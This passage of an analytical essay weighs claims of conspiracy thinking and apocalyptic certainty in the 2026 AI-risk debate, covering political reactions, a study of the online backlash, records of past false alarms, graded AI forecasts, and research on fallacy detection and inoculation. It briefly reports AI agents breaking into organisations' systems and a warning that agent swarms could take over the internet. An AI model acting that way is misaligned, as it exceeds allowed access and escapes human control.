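This fails the first part of Dow's test because it rules out every explanation except orchestration. An obvious alternative was that AI agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' systems. The editorial also undermines its point about suddenness by mentioning that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned of extinction three years earlier, and Stephen Hawking nine years before them.

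On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Two days later *The Nation* published Futrelle's article about "AI risk deniers". The phrase implies that people are refusing to accept evidence, not that they are plotting. But Futrelle's evidence ranges from the break-ins, which the companies themselves disclosed, to Coxon's fear of extinction by 2030, which most AI researchers would consider unlikely. Someone could accept that the break-ins happened and still doubt that extinction will come by 2030.

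President Trump responded to the calls for regulation the same day with posts about a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that only China was happy about the conspiracy and compared fears of AI to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He also wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, but didn't say where Xi had announced it.

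Dow uses these posts as an example of conspiratorial rhetoric that dismisses serious questions. He says Trump treated the debate as part of a hidden effort to help a foreign adversary, without giving evidence of one. Trump's wording was slightly weaker, since he said the adversary was happy about a conspiracy, not that the conspiracy was meant to help it. But he alleged a conspiracy, gave no evidence for it and considered no other reason for people's worry, so his posts also fail the first part of the test.

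It is less clear whether they fail the second part. Trump grouped the warnings with older "hoaxes", which gave him a ready way to dismiss new evidence. But ABC News reported that he also claimed his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies there was something to prevent.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If strong regulation would ruin AI companies, their leaders were speaking against their own interests, which normally makes a warning more credible. Supporters of the regulatory capture theory assume instead that regulation would help these companies. It could do either, depending on the rules. Expensive safety tests might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, while a ban on more powerful models would deprive it of its next product.

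The industry's leaders also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a slower pace, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, called the risks overblown. When Trump phoned Huang during a podcast interview on 14 September, the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if development slowed, so Huang had an interest as well.

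### Johnston's study of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the attacks on AI safety advocates. He had an interest in the answer because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. He published the study on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic.

The method had three steps:

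1. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets.
2. He identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash.
3. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and tracked how often each appeared.

The nine lines of attack included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability laws could take the place of new regulation, and criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. All nine rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

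Johnston concluded that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had produced or amplified much of the material. The network included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, an industry-affiliated advocacy group. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

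The study is useful evidence about who was speaking and what interests they had, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. After a resignation that drew 173 million views, a burst of similar posts was probably about as likely without coordination as with it. Risk proponents presumably posted much more than usual that week too, but the study has no matching sample of their tweets for comparison.

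The study also can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people with industry ties, because Johnston searched for keywords associated with the backlash and then picked out accounts that promoted it. His sample comes mainly from one website. The argument about liability laws is an ordinary policy position that a person could hold without attacking anyone's motives.

Payments, shared drafts or instructions would be more persuasive evidence of coordination. Johnston had reported something slightly closer to this in January in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), which described suspicious similarities in posts by over a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Shared wording is better evidence than shared timing, because people who react independently to the same news seldom choose the same phrases. But influencers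 may copy one another without being paid, and Johnston said only that the similarities "hint at" a coordinated effort.

He acknowledged that many well-funded groups on his own side are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also argued that when critics of AI safety accuse their opponents of running a concerted campaign, the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

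There is evidence that risk proponents organise politically. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that leaders of the Center for AI Safety held talks about creating Humans First, a group meant to win over conservatives. An activist who took part thought the centre's warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a movement on. This is ordinary politics, like much of Leading the Future's work, but it still gives readers a reason to ask who is paying for a campaign.

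The two sides compare as follows on the three claims:

| Claim | Risk proponents | Risk sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| They have an interest | Yes, for company leaders and campaign groups. Coxon gave up stock options. | Yes, for Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. Some prominent critics have no known industry ties. |
| They coordinate with others | Yes, openly, through joint statements and campaign groups. The evidence of hidden help for Coxon comes from unnamed sources. | Yes, openly, through groups such as Leading the Future. Similar posts suggest hidden coordination but don't prove it. |
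| They treat contrary facts as part of a plot | Johnston doesn't, since he reports critics who don't fit his explanation. | Trump and the Issues & Insights editorial come close. Goertzel, Serazio and Kayser-Bril don't. |

Johnston's remark is accurate about interests and, as far as the evidence goes, about coordination. It doesn't extend to belief in an all-embracing plot. The clearest examples of that belief from September came from people who dismissed the danger, but this may only reflect which statements attracted attention, because nobody has counted how often each side makes such claims. A risk proponent who assumed that every sceptic was paid by the industry would be making the same mistake, and the unpaid critics in Johnston's sample are evidence against that assumption.

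## Apocalyptic certainty and the record of past alarms

Apocalyptic certainty means predicting total disaster with almost no room for doubt, often by a particular date. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but worth preventing does not show this certainty, much like a homeowner who buys fire insurance. A conditional warning, which predicts disaster only if people take a certain step, counts as apocalyptic certainty only if the speaker is almost sure that disaster would follow.

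### Certain doom and certain safety

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning. They think people can still choose not to build a superintelligence, and they want governments to stop anyone from doing so. They don't say that everyone is bound to die, and they give no date. But they are almost certain that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Soares "believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone". The sign of apocalyptic certainty fits that belief, but not their view of the future as a whole.

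This much certainty is hard to justify. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of the conclusion, a person would need to be about 99.8 per cent sure of every step. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, as Yampolskiy does, that many routes lead to the same disaster. This reply helps only if the routes don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption, for example that developers won't learn to control such systems in time.

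The sign doesn't fit most researchers who put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade has a deadline, but someone who holds it can still expect humanity to survive. Alexander's highest figure is one in three. Over half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least 10 per cent, so such estimates are common in the field. They may still be too high, but a critic would have to show that the evidence supports a lower number.

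Some dismissals are at least as confident as the most extreme warnings. LeCun's reported estimate of less than 0.01 per cent means odds of more than 9,999 to 1 against catastrophe, while Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent means odds of 999 to 1 in favour. By these odds, LeCun is about ten times as confident as Yampolskiy. President Trump called the danger a hoax, which leaves no room for doubt.

A very low probability is often reasonable. Most imaginable disasters never happen, and people can reasonably doubt that Martians will invade without studying Mars. But a precise low figure normally comes from a long record, like that of airline crashes, or from a well-tested theory, and neither exists for superintelligence. LeCun's estimate also has to cover every route to catastrophe, so if there were ten separate routes, their average probability would have to be below about 0.001 per cent.

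Weiss-Blatt and colleagues object to predictions of doom made with absolute certainty, but neither the Hoofnagles' checklist nor Cook's has an entry for excessive confidence that something is safe. This is probably because they started from different cases. Tobacco companies spent decades calling the link between smoking and cancer an open question, so people who studied them learned to look for too much doubt. Critics of alarm learned to look for overconfidence because they studied failed prophets. An investor who is certain that AI is harmless resembles neither the tobacco companies nor the prophets.

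Yampolskiy's catalogue includes the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but he objects to the claim itself, not to how confidently people make it. A fairer entry would cover anyone who is more certain than the evidence allows, and Yampolskiy would have to answer that objection too.

A deadline makes a prediction easier to check, though critics also tend to treat it as a mark of the false prophet. Suppose one person gives a 99 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 10 per cent. If people are still here after ten years, the evidence favours the second forecast by 90 to 1, because the first gave survival a 1 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent. But survival would barely help decide between an estimate of 10 per cent and LeCun's, because both make survival likely.

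### Two collections of past alarms

Many sceptics argue from predictions that have already failed. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, Bolt (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has admitted to being wrong about AI and jobs. The mistake is a good reason to doubt Hinton's forecasts of how quickly AI will replace workers, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI. The Issues & Insights editorial that set Coxon beside Paul Ehrlich and Greta Thunberg also relied on a few hand-picked examples, which can't show how often alarms fail. Two groups of researchers tried to count the failures and reached opposite conclusions.

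The first group wanted to predict what would become of the alarm over global warming. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, presented its results to a congressional subcommittee. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) used structured analogies, a method in which forecasters find similar past situations, code how each turned out, and use the results to predict the present case. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript from the same project, Green (2011) explains how they chose the cases.

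The second group asked whether governments that act on early warnings regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed cases that other writers had called false alarms.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | A literature search and nominations from experts, which produced 71 proposals | A literature search and interviews, which produced 88 alleged false alarms |
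| Which cases qualified | 26 forecasts of catastrophe from human effects on the physical environment, with backing from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action | All 88, for review |
| What made an alarm false | The forecast was inaccurate | Regulators acted, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk wasn't there |
| Who decided | Armstrong and Green | Hansen and Tickner, relying on scientific reviews where they existed |
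| Count | 26 of 26 false. Governments intervened in 23 cases and did harm in 20 | 4 of 88 false |
| Verdict | The alarm over global warming will also prove false and lead to harm | Fear of false alarms is misplaced |

Both lists include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, radon in homes and mercury in fish, all of which Hansen and Tickner classify as real risks. Armstrong and colleagues also include second-hand smoke, lead in petrol, and asbestos and lung disease. Asbestos does cause lung disease, so it is hard to see how they could conclude that none of the 26 forecasts was correct.

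One explanation is that they used the word "false" loosely. According to PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), the alarms were false either completely or to such an extent that the remedies "caused greater harm than the supposed problem". By that definition, a warning about a real danger counts as false if the government's response does more harm than the danger itself.

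The coding was also unreliable. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had worked on radon, liked the general approach but questioned the scores for the two cases he knew about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he reports that Armstrong and Green gave the radon forecast a −1, their code for a forecast in the wrong direction, which would mean that radon in homes saves lives. They also gave a −1 to the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which should have scored 0 because the usual view is that wiring has no effect. Gelman also doubted that these cases were similar enough to global warming. Radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, a serious but limited harm.

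Armstrong and colleagues described their findings as preliminary and invited corrections. But they had already recommended that the government stop funding climate research, and *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) repeats the conclusion that all 26 forecasts were wrong.

Their criticism of how people make such forecasts is more persuasive. They say none of the 26 alarms came from scientific forecasting methods, and they cite a study in which 284 experts made over 82,000 political and economic forecasts and did no better than novices. If experts are equally poor at forecasting the long-term effects of AI, neither Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 per cent nor LeCun's of 0.01 per cent deserves much weight.

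Hansen and Tickner took more care over individual cases, but their definition of a false alarm is very narrow. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and the American swine flu programme of 1976. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism isn't among them, because no government stopped the vaccinations. Most people would still call that fear a false alarm, since large studies found no link and British vaccination rates fell while it lasted.

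The share of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Hansen and Tickner's four cases are about 5 per cent of the total. Leaving out the undecided cases and the two categories about partial or competing risks, and treating all 11 unregulated alarms as false, raises the share to 15 of 43, or 35 per cent. That is probably too high, since some of the unregulated alarms may have been justified. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

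### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Neither group took a fair sample of all warnings. Armstrong and colleagues asked experts for earlier cases of "widespread alarm", and the word "alarm" may have made them think of false alarms more readily than correct warnings. Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics of regulation had already called false. They found that 28 of these were real risks, which is good evidence that such critics are often wrong. But this finding doesn't show how often warnings in general are false, and it can't support their conclusion that false alarms are rarer than ignored warnings, because they didn't count ignored warnings in the same way.

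The European Environment Agency had selected the opposite kind of case for its first report on early warnings, in 2001. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, that report contained 14 case studies, and Hansen and Tickner say that in all of them people failed to act on a justified warning. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

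The share of false alarms is therefore 100 per cent in one collection, about 5 per cent in another and zero in a third. A base rate for warnings about AI could be almost anything, depending on which collection is used. Guest recommends the agency's reports to support the view that AI companies are misleading the public, while Issues & Insights picks out environmental predictions that it thinks failed. In both cases, the compilers selected examples of what they were looking for.

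AI doesn't qualify for Armstrong and colleagues' list, since the feared catastrophe wouldn't come from human effects on the physical environment. A sceptic has to widen the category to apply their result to AI, perhaps to all new technologies or all predictions of doom. A risk proponent could just as well narrow it to warnings from people who helped create the technology.

But suppose that AI did belong on the list and that all 26 alarms were false. If 5 per cent of such alarms were true, the chance of finding no true ones among 26 would still be about one in four. If 10 per cent were true, the chance would be about 6 per cent. So 26 false alarms would be strong evidence that most alarms of this kind are false, and a good reason to distrust a forecaster who is nearly certain of disaster but offers no special argument for it. They would be only weak evidence against a risk of 5 per cent, the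 median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Alexander's reply, and warnings that people acted on

Scott Alexander examines the argument from past failures in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The title refers to the popular argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. Alexander tries to work out what general principle the coffee example is meant to support. One candidate is that most technologies don't go wrong. But he also points out that plenty of prophecies about mass death have come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

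His readers raised good objections in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One doubted that anyone had predicted those disasters early enough for the predictions to count as successful long-term forecasts. Another proposed a better principle, that most threats don't materialise when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it applies better to an executive selling AI than to Coxon, who gave up stock options.

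A third reader thought the coffee story worked fairly well against high-status people who know little about the subject, but badly against Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who know a great deal about AI. The reader suggested that a closer comparison for them would be the Manhattan Project scientists who warned that nuclear weapons might cause human extinction. Those weapons haven't killed everyone, but few people would say the scientists were worrying about nothing.

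An alarm can also look false because people acted on it. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and someone who knows only that the worst never happened may conclude that the scientists exaggerated. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that climate change deniers argue this way about both the ozone layer and the millennium bug, a fault that programmers feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000.

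This reply could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence. One check is to look at places where people took no precautions. Another reader had expected the millennium bug to do serious damage because, by the reader's own estimate, about half of small businesses had done nothing about it. Little went wrong even at those businesses, which suggests that the danger was smaller than people feared. But somebody else wondered whether the businesses were using software its makers had already fixed.

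The swine flu scare was a genuine false alarm by this check. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The programme reached about 40 million of 200 million Americans before officials suspended it over a possible link with a rare neurological disease. Swine flu didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so American vaccinations can't explain its absence.

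Yet the warning was reasonable. Hansen and Tickner say every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, and even with hindsight they don't think the decision was obviously wrong. They are more critical of how officials reached it. One adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. A false alarm isn't necessarily alarmist, since a warning can fit the evidence available at the time and still turn out wrong. Even a perfect count of failed warnings therefore wouldn't show how many were irresponsible.

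The record of past alarms also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Every extinction prediction in the record must have failed, whether the danger was imaginary or people were lucky. This applies only to disasters that would kill everyone. Many people would probably have survived a third world war, so the failure of Morgenthau's 1979 prediction of one does carry some weight as evidence.

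### Forecasts that can be checked

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge, because the dates for many of them have already passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it on two tests.

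| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
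| Solution of a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds of important problems solved by October 2026 |

The AI researchers' forecast about mathematics covered problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw such progress, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Confident dismissals can be as wrong as confident alarms. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point.

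Experts predicted AI progress over a year or two better than the public did, though they weren't especially accurate. Their better results also limit what Armstrong and colleagues can claim about expertise.

A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 predictions it calls the "loudest". Five had come due by 15 August 2026, and only one of those had succeeded, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's claim about radiologists and the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold and have early dates, so it isn't surprising that most of those due had failed. This result is compatible with Todd's, since Todd also found that company leaders expected things too soon.

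The same is true of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI advances extremely fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd puts the overall figure at 70 to 90 per cent and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It came closer than the cautious forecasts did, though many readers would have called it alarmist about the speed of progress.

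This weakens the case of sceptics whose main argument was that powerful AI is decades away. It also gives some reason to listen to people who predicted the pace correctly. But a catastrophe requires AI to escape human control as well as to become very capable, and test scores measure only ability. An optimist who expects AI to cure most diseases and a pessimist who expects it to kill everyone could have made the same forecast for FrontierMath. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes about test scores within months, whereas nobody has had practice predicting extinction.

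## Experiments on people and programs that apply the lists

People can use a warning sign to separate good arguments from bad ones only if they agree on when it is present. If two careful readers often disagree about whether an article cherry-picks, the verdict depends on who scores it. Researchers have measured how well readers agree on such signs, mostly using texts about health and the climate.

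### Agreement between scorers

In *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 184 false health claims, most about COVID, each of which misrepresented a scientific paper. Three master's students reconstructed the reasoning that led from each paper to the claim and named the fallacy at each faulty step. They worked from fact-checkers' articles, so they already knew the claim was false and roughly why. Even so, when at least two students had found the same faulty step, their agreement on which fallacy it was reached only 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha).

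Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among scorers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The students' score of 0.52 means they disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Researchers who classify texts usually want at least 0.667. Agreement was no higher in two earlier studies of fallacy labels, which reported 0.47 and 0.52 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa.

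One reason for the disagreement is that more than one name can fit the same mistake. In one case, a study found that the coronavirus's spike protein interferes with the repair of DNA, and someone concluded that vaccines do the same. A scorer could correctly say either that the argument uses "spike protein" ambiguously or that it treats two different proteins as equivalent. The choice hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the argument is bad, but it changes the count of how often each sign occurs.

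The most common label was the "fallacy of exclusion", which means leaving out critical information and is close to cherry-picking. Glockner and colleagues admit that it could apply to every faulty step in their collection, and they had told the students to prefer more specific labels. Cherry-picking probably has the same weakness, because almost any argument leaves out something an opponent considers important.

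The students agreed more, at 0.73, on whether a link in a fact-check led to a misrepresented paper, a question that is closer to plain fact.

In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) asked four people to label 958 social media claims by the climate denial narrative each expressed, if any. The labels describe a claim's content rather than its method of argument, but two resemble entries on the checklists.

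| Label | Claims that at least one person gave this label | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise is exaggerated | 22 | 0.80 |
| No disinformation | 776 | 0.72 |
| The warming is a natural cycle | 94 | 0.56 |
| The science is uncertain or unsound | 70 | 0.55 |
| Climate change is a conspiracy | 6 | 0.25 |
| The climate movement is alarmist, political or biased | 26 | 0.24 |

The scorers agreed well on a claim about sea level and poorly on accusations of conspiracy and alarmism. Alpha can be misleadingly low for rare labels, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much the scorers' positive cases overlapped, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The result was 0.26 for the conspiracy label and 0.22 for the alarmism label.

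Some of the disputed cases looked innocent. One post said that scientists were still working on the final numbers for the projected rise in sea level. A scientist could easily have written this as neutral reporting, but the two researchers who settled disagreements took the word "final" as a hint that the science was in doubt, and labelled the post as disinformation. Scorers also applied the label for blaming warming on causes such as changes in land use 12 times, and a second scorer never agreed. These posts mentioned subjects like deforestation but were accurate, so the scorer had reacted to the topic.

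### Programs that look for fallacies

A program applies the same rule every time, which removes disagreement between scorers, but it can still make mistakes. Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*, trained a language model to recognise 12 fallacies from Cook's FLICC taxonomy. They labelled 2,509 short texts, kept 256 for the final test, and reported an average F1 score of 0.73. Two earlier programs, each tested on its own set of climate texts, had scored 0.21 and 0.29.

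F1 combines two questions: how many of the real cases the program found, and how many of its accusations were correct. The formula is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of cases missed. The test contained 31 examples of cherry-picking. The program found 24 of them, missed 7, and wrongly gave the label to 7 other texts. Its F1 for cherry-picking was therefore 48/62, or 0.77.

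| Fallacy | Test texts | F1 of the trained model | F1 of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Conspiracy theory | 22 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ad hominem | 37 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Cherry-picking | 31 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Impossible expectations | 21 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Slothful induction (ignoring relevant evidence) | 25 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The formula doesn't count sound arguments that a program correctly leaves unlabelled. This study included no sound arguments, because all 2,509 texts were misinformation and each carried one of the 12 labels. The trained model could not answer "no fallacy", so it could have scored a perfect 1.00 and still labelled every sound argument outside the study as a fallacy. GPT-4 answered "None" for four texts, and the scoring counted those answers as mistakes.

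The study therefore shows that a program can often tell one climate fallacy from another, but it can't show how often the program would find a fallacy where there is none. Glockner and colleagues' collection can't show this either. Zanartu and colleagues have put their model online, and it will presumably find a fallacy in any text a visitor enters.

The perfect score for fake experts also comes from only seven texts. Climate deniers often reuse the same material, such as a petition signed by more than 31,000 American scientists, few of whom were climate experts. The model may partly have learned to recognise these claims, which wouldn't help it with an article about AI. Zanartu and colleagues found that fallacies requiring background knowledge were harder to detect. This supports Andy West's objection that a scorer has to know the field well.

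The GPT-4 scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from a version released in January 2024. That version got 32 per cent of the labels right, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got about 20 per cent. In the ClimateCheck contest, held in January and February 2026, one team used the much newer GPT-5.1, though stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 when every labelling decision counted equally, but 0.58 when every label counted equally, because it did worse on rare labels. Qwen3-8B, a small open model prompted to reason step by step, scored higher on the second measure, at 0.63.

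These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the contest tested for denial stories, not fallacies. They are more useful for checking how often programs wrongly label claims as disinformation, since most of the contest's claims contained none. The programs usually erred by missing disinformation. Their most common wrong answer was "no disinformation", and they gave too few labels to 4.8 per cent of claims and too many to only 0.6 per cent. But they only had to match posts to a fixed set of well-known climate claims, which is easier than deciding whether someone making an unfamiliar argument is demanding too much proof.

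### Better judgement or more suspicion

Psychologists have studied whether people who learn the warning signs can use them on their own reading. They call the approach "inoculation" because seeing a weak dose of manipulation is meant to help people recognise the real thing later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about common manipulation techniques.

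Two online games serve the same purpose by having players spread fake news themselves. Players of *Bad News* gather followers with six techniques, including conspiracy theories, emotional language and discrediting opponents. *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID, teaches fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. Fake experts and conspiracy theories are on the denialism list, and fearmongering would fit any list of alarmist signs.

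To judge whether such training works, researchers have to separate discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, from response bias, a general tendency to answer "false" or "true" whatever the item. Suppose that before training, a reader sees 100 false stories and 100 true ones, and calls 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones false. If the reader rejects 75 false stories after training and still only 20 true ones, discrimination has improved. But if the reader now rejects 34 true stories as well as the 75 false ones, then under the standard model of such judgements discrimination is unchanged, and the reader has only become more inclined to answer "false".

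The added suspicion also makes each accusation weaker evidence that a story is false. Before training, this reader was three times as likely to call a false story false as to call a true story false. After training, the ratio was about 2.2.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this distinction to five published studies of the two games. They measured discrimination as the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances of true stories against mistaken acceptances of false ones. The area is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses the two. Their measure of response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means more suspicion. Some of their results were:

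| Group | Discrimination before and after | Suspicion before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group for *Go Viral!*, 235 people | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and false stories were comparable, the games made people more suspicious but no better at telling true stories from false ones. People who never played *Go Viral!* improved almost as much as those who did, so without a control group the study would have overstated the game's effect.

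There is strong evidence that players became more suspicious, but weaker evidence that their discrimination did not improve. Discrimination rose slightly in seven of the eight groups of players, by about 0.02 on average, and hardly changed in the five control groups. Several groups had fewer than 100 players, too few to detect such a small gain reliably. A larger collection of experiments could find an improvement that these studies missed.

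*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both inoculation games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis of 33 experiments for its open data and for being registered in advance. His one hesitation is that all 33 came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them won't remove it. Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who are independent of that group. They collected their own data and found more scepticism but no better ability to tell true from false.

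*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants in a network meta-analysis, a method that uses shared comparison groups to compare several treatments at once, including some never tested directly against each other. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to judge items false but no better at telling true from false.

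| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | From five published studies | 33, all from one research group | 30, found by searching four databases |
| Training | Two games | Games and videos | Several kinds, including inoculation |
| Discrimination | No improvement on comparable items | Improved | No improvement from inoculation |
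| Suspicion | Increased | No increase | Increased |

Sun and colleagues' total provides less evidence on this question than its size suggests. According to their supporting information, only 729 people in the main analysis and 2,711 in the extended one received inoculation alone. They also reduced every rating scale to true or false. On scales with a middle point, such as the seven-point scales used for both games, they treated middle answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them. Exclusions came to about 28 per cent overall. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham kept the whole scale, which preserves more information about people who were unsure.

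Inoculation probably makes people slightly better at judging items like those in the experiments. Researchers have not yet settled whether it also makes them more suspicious. Simchon and colleagues have by far the most data on inoculation, but an independent group needs to replicate their result.

Feedback might help, since readers who learn that they have made a false accusation can adjust. Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback alone, but only 57 people received it, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Another 1,466 people received both inoculation and feedback, but the estimated change in their discrimination a week later was so uncertain that it allowed for a large improvement or a large decline.

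Paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort, which a list of techniques can't fix.

The results of all these experiments also depend on how the researchers chose the items. In the largest *Bad News* study, they wrote three false stories, each to display a technique the game teaches, and took two true stories from real news. This design tied the techniques to false stories, so a player who learned to distrust the techniques would score well even if honest writers outside the experiment used them just as often.

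### Who counts as an expert

The people in these experiments mostly had no stake in the stories they judged, but readers of arguments about AI often do. An experiment on other disputed risks shows how much having a stake can affect the way people apply the "fake experts" sign.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine advising a friend who was thinking of reading a book about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed-handgun laws. The book's fictional author always had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers chose at random whether the excerpt from the book described the risk as high or low. Participants read the excerpt and said whether the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

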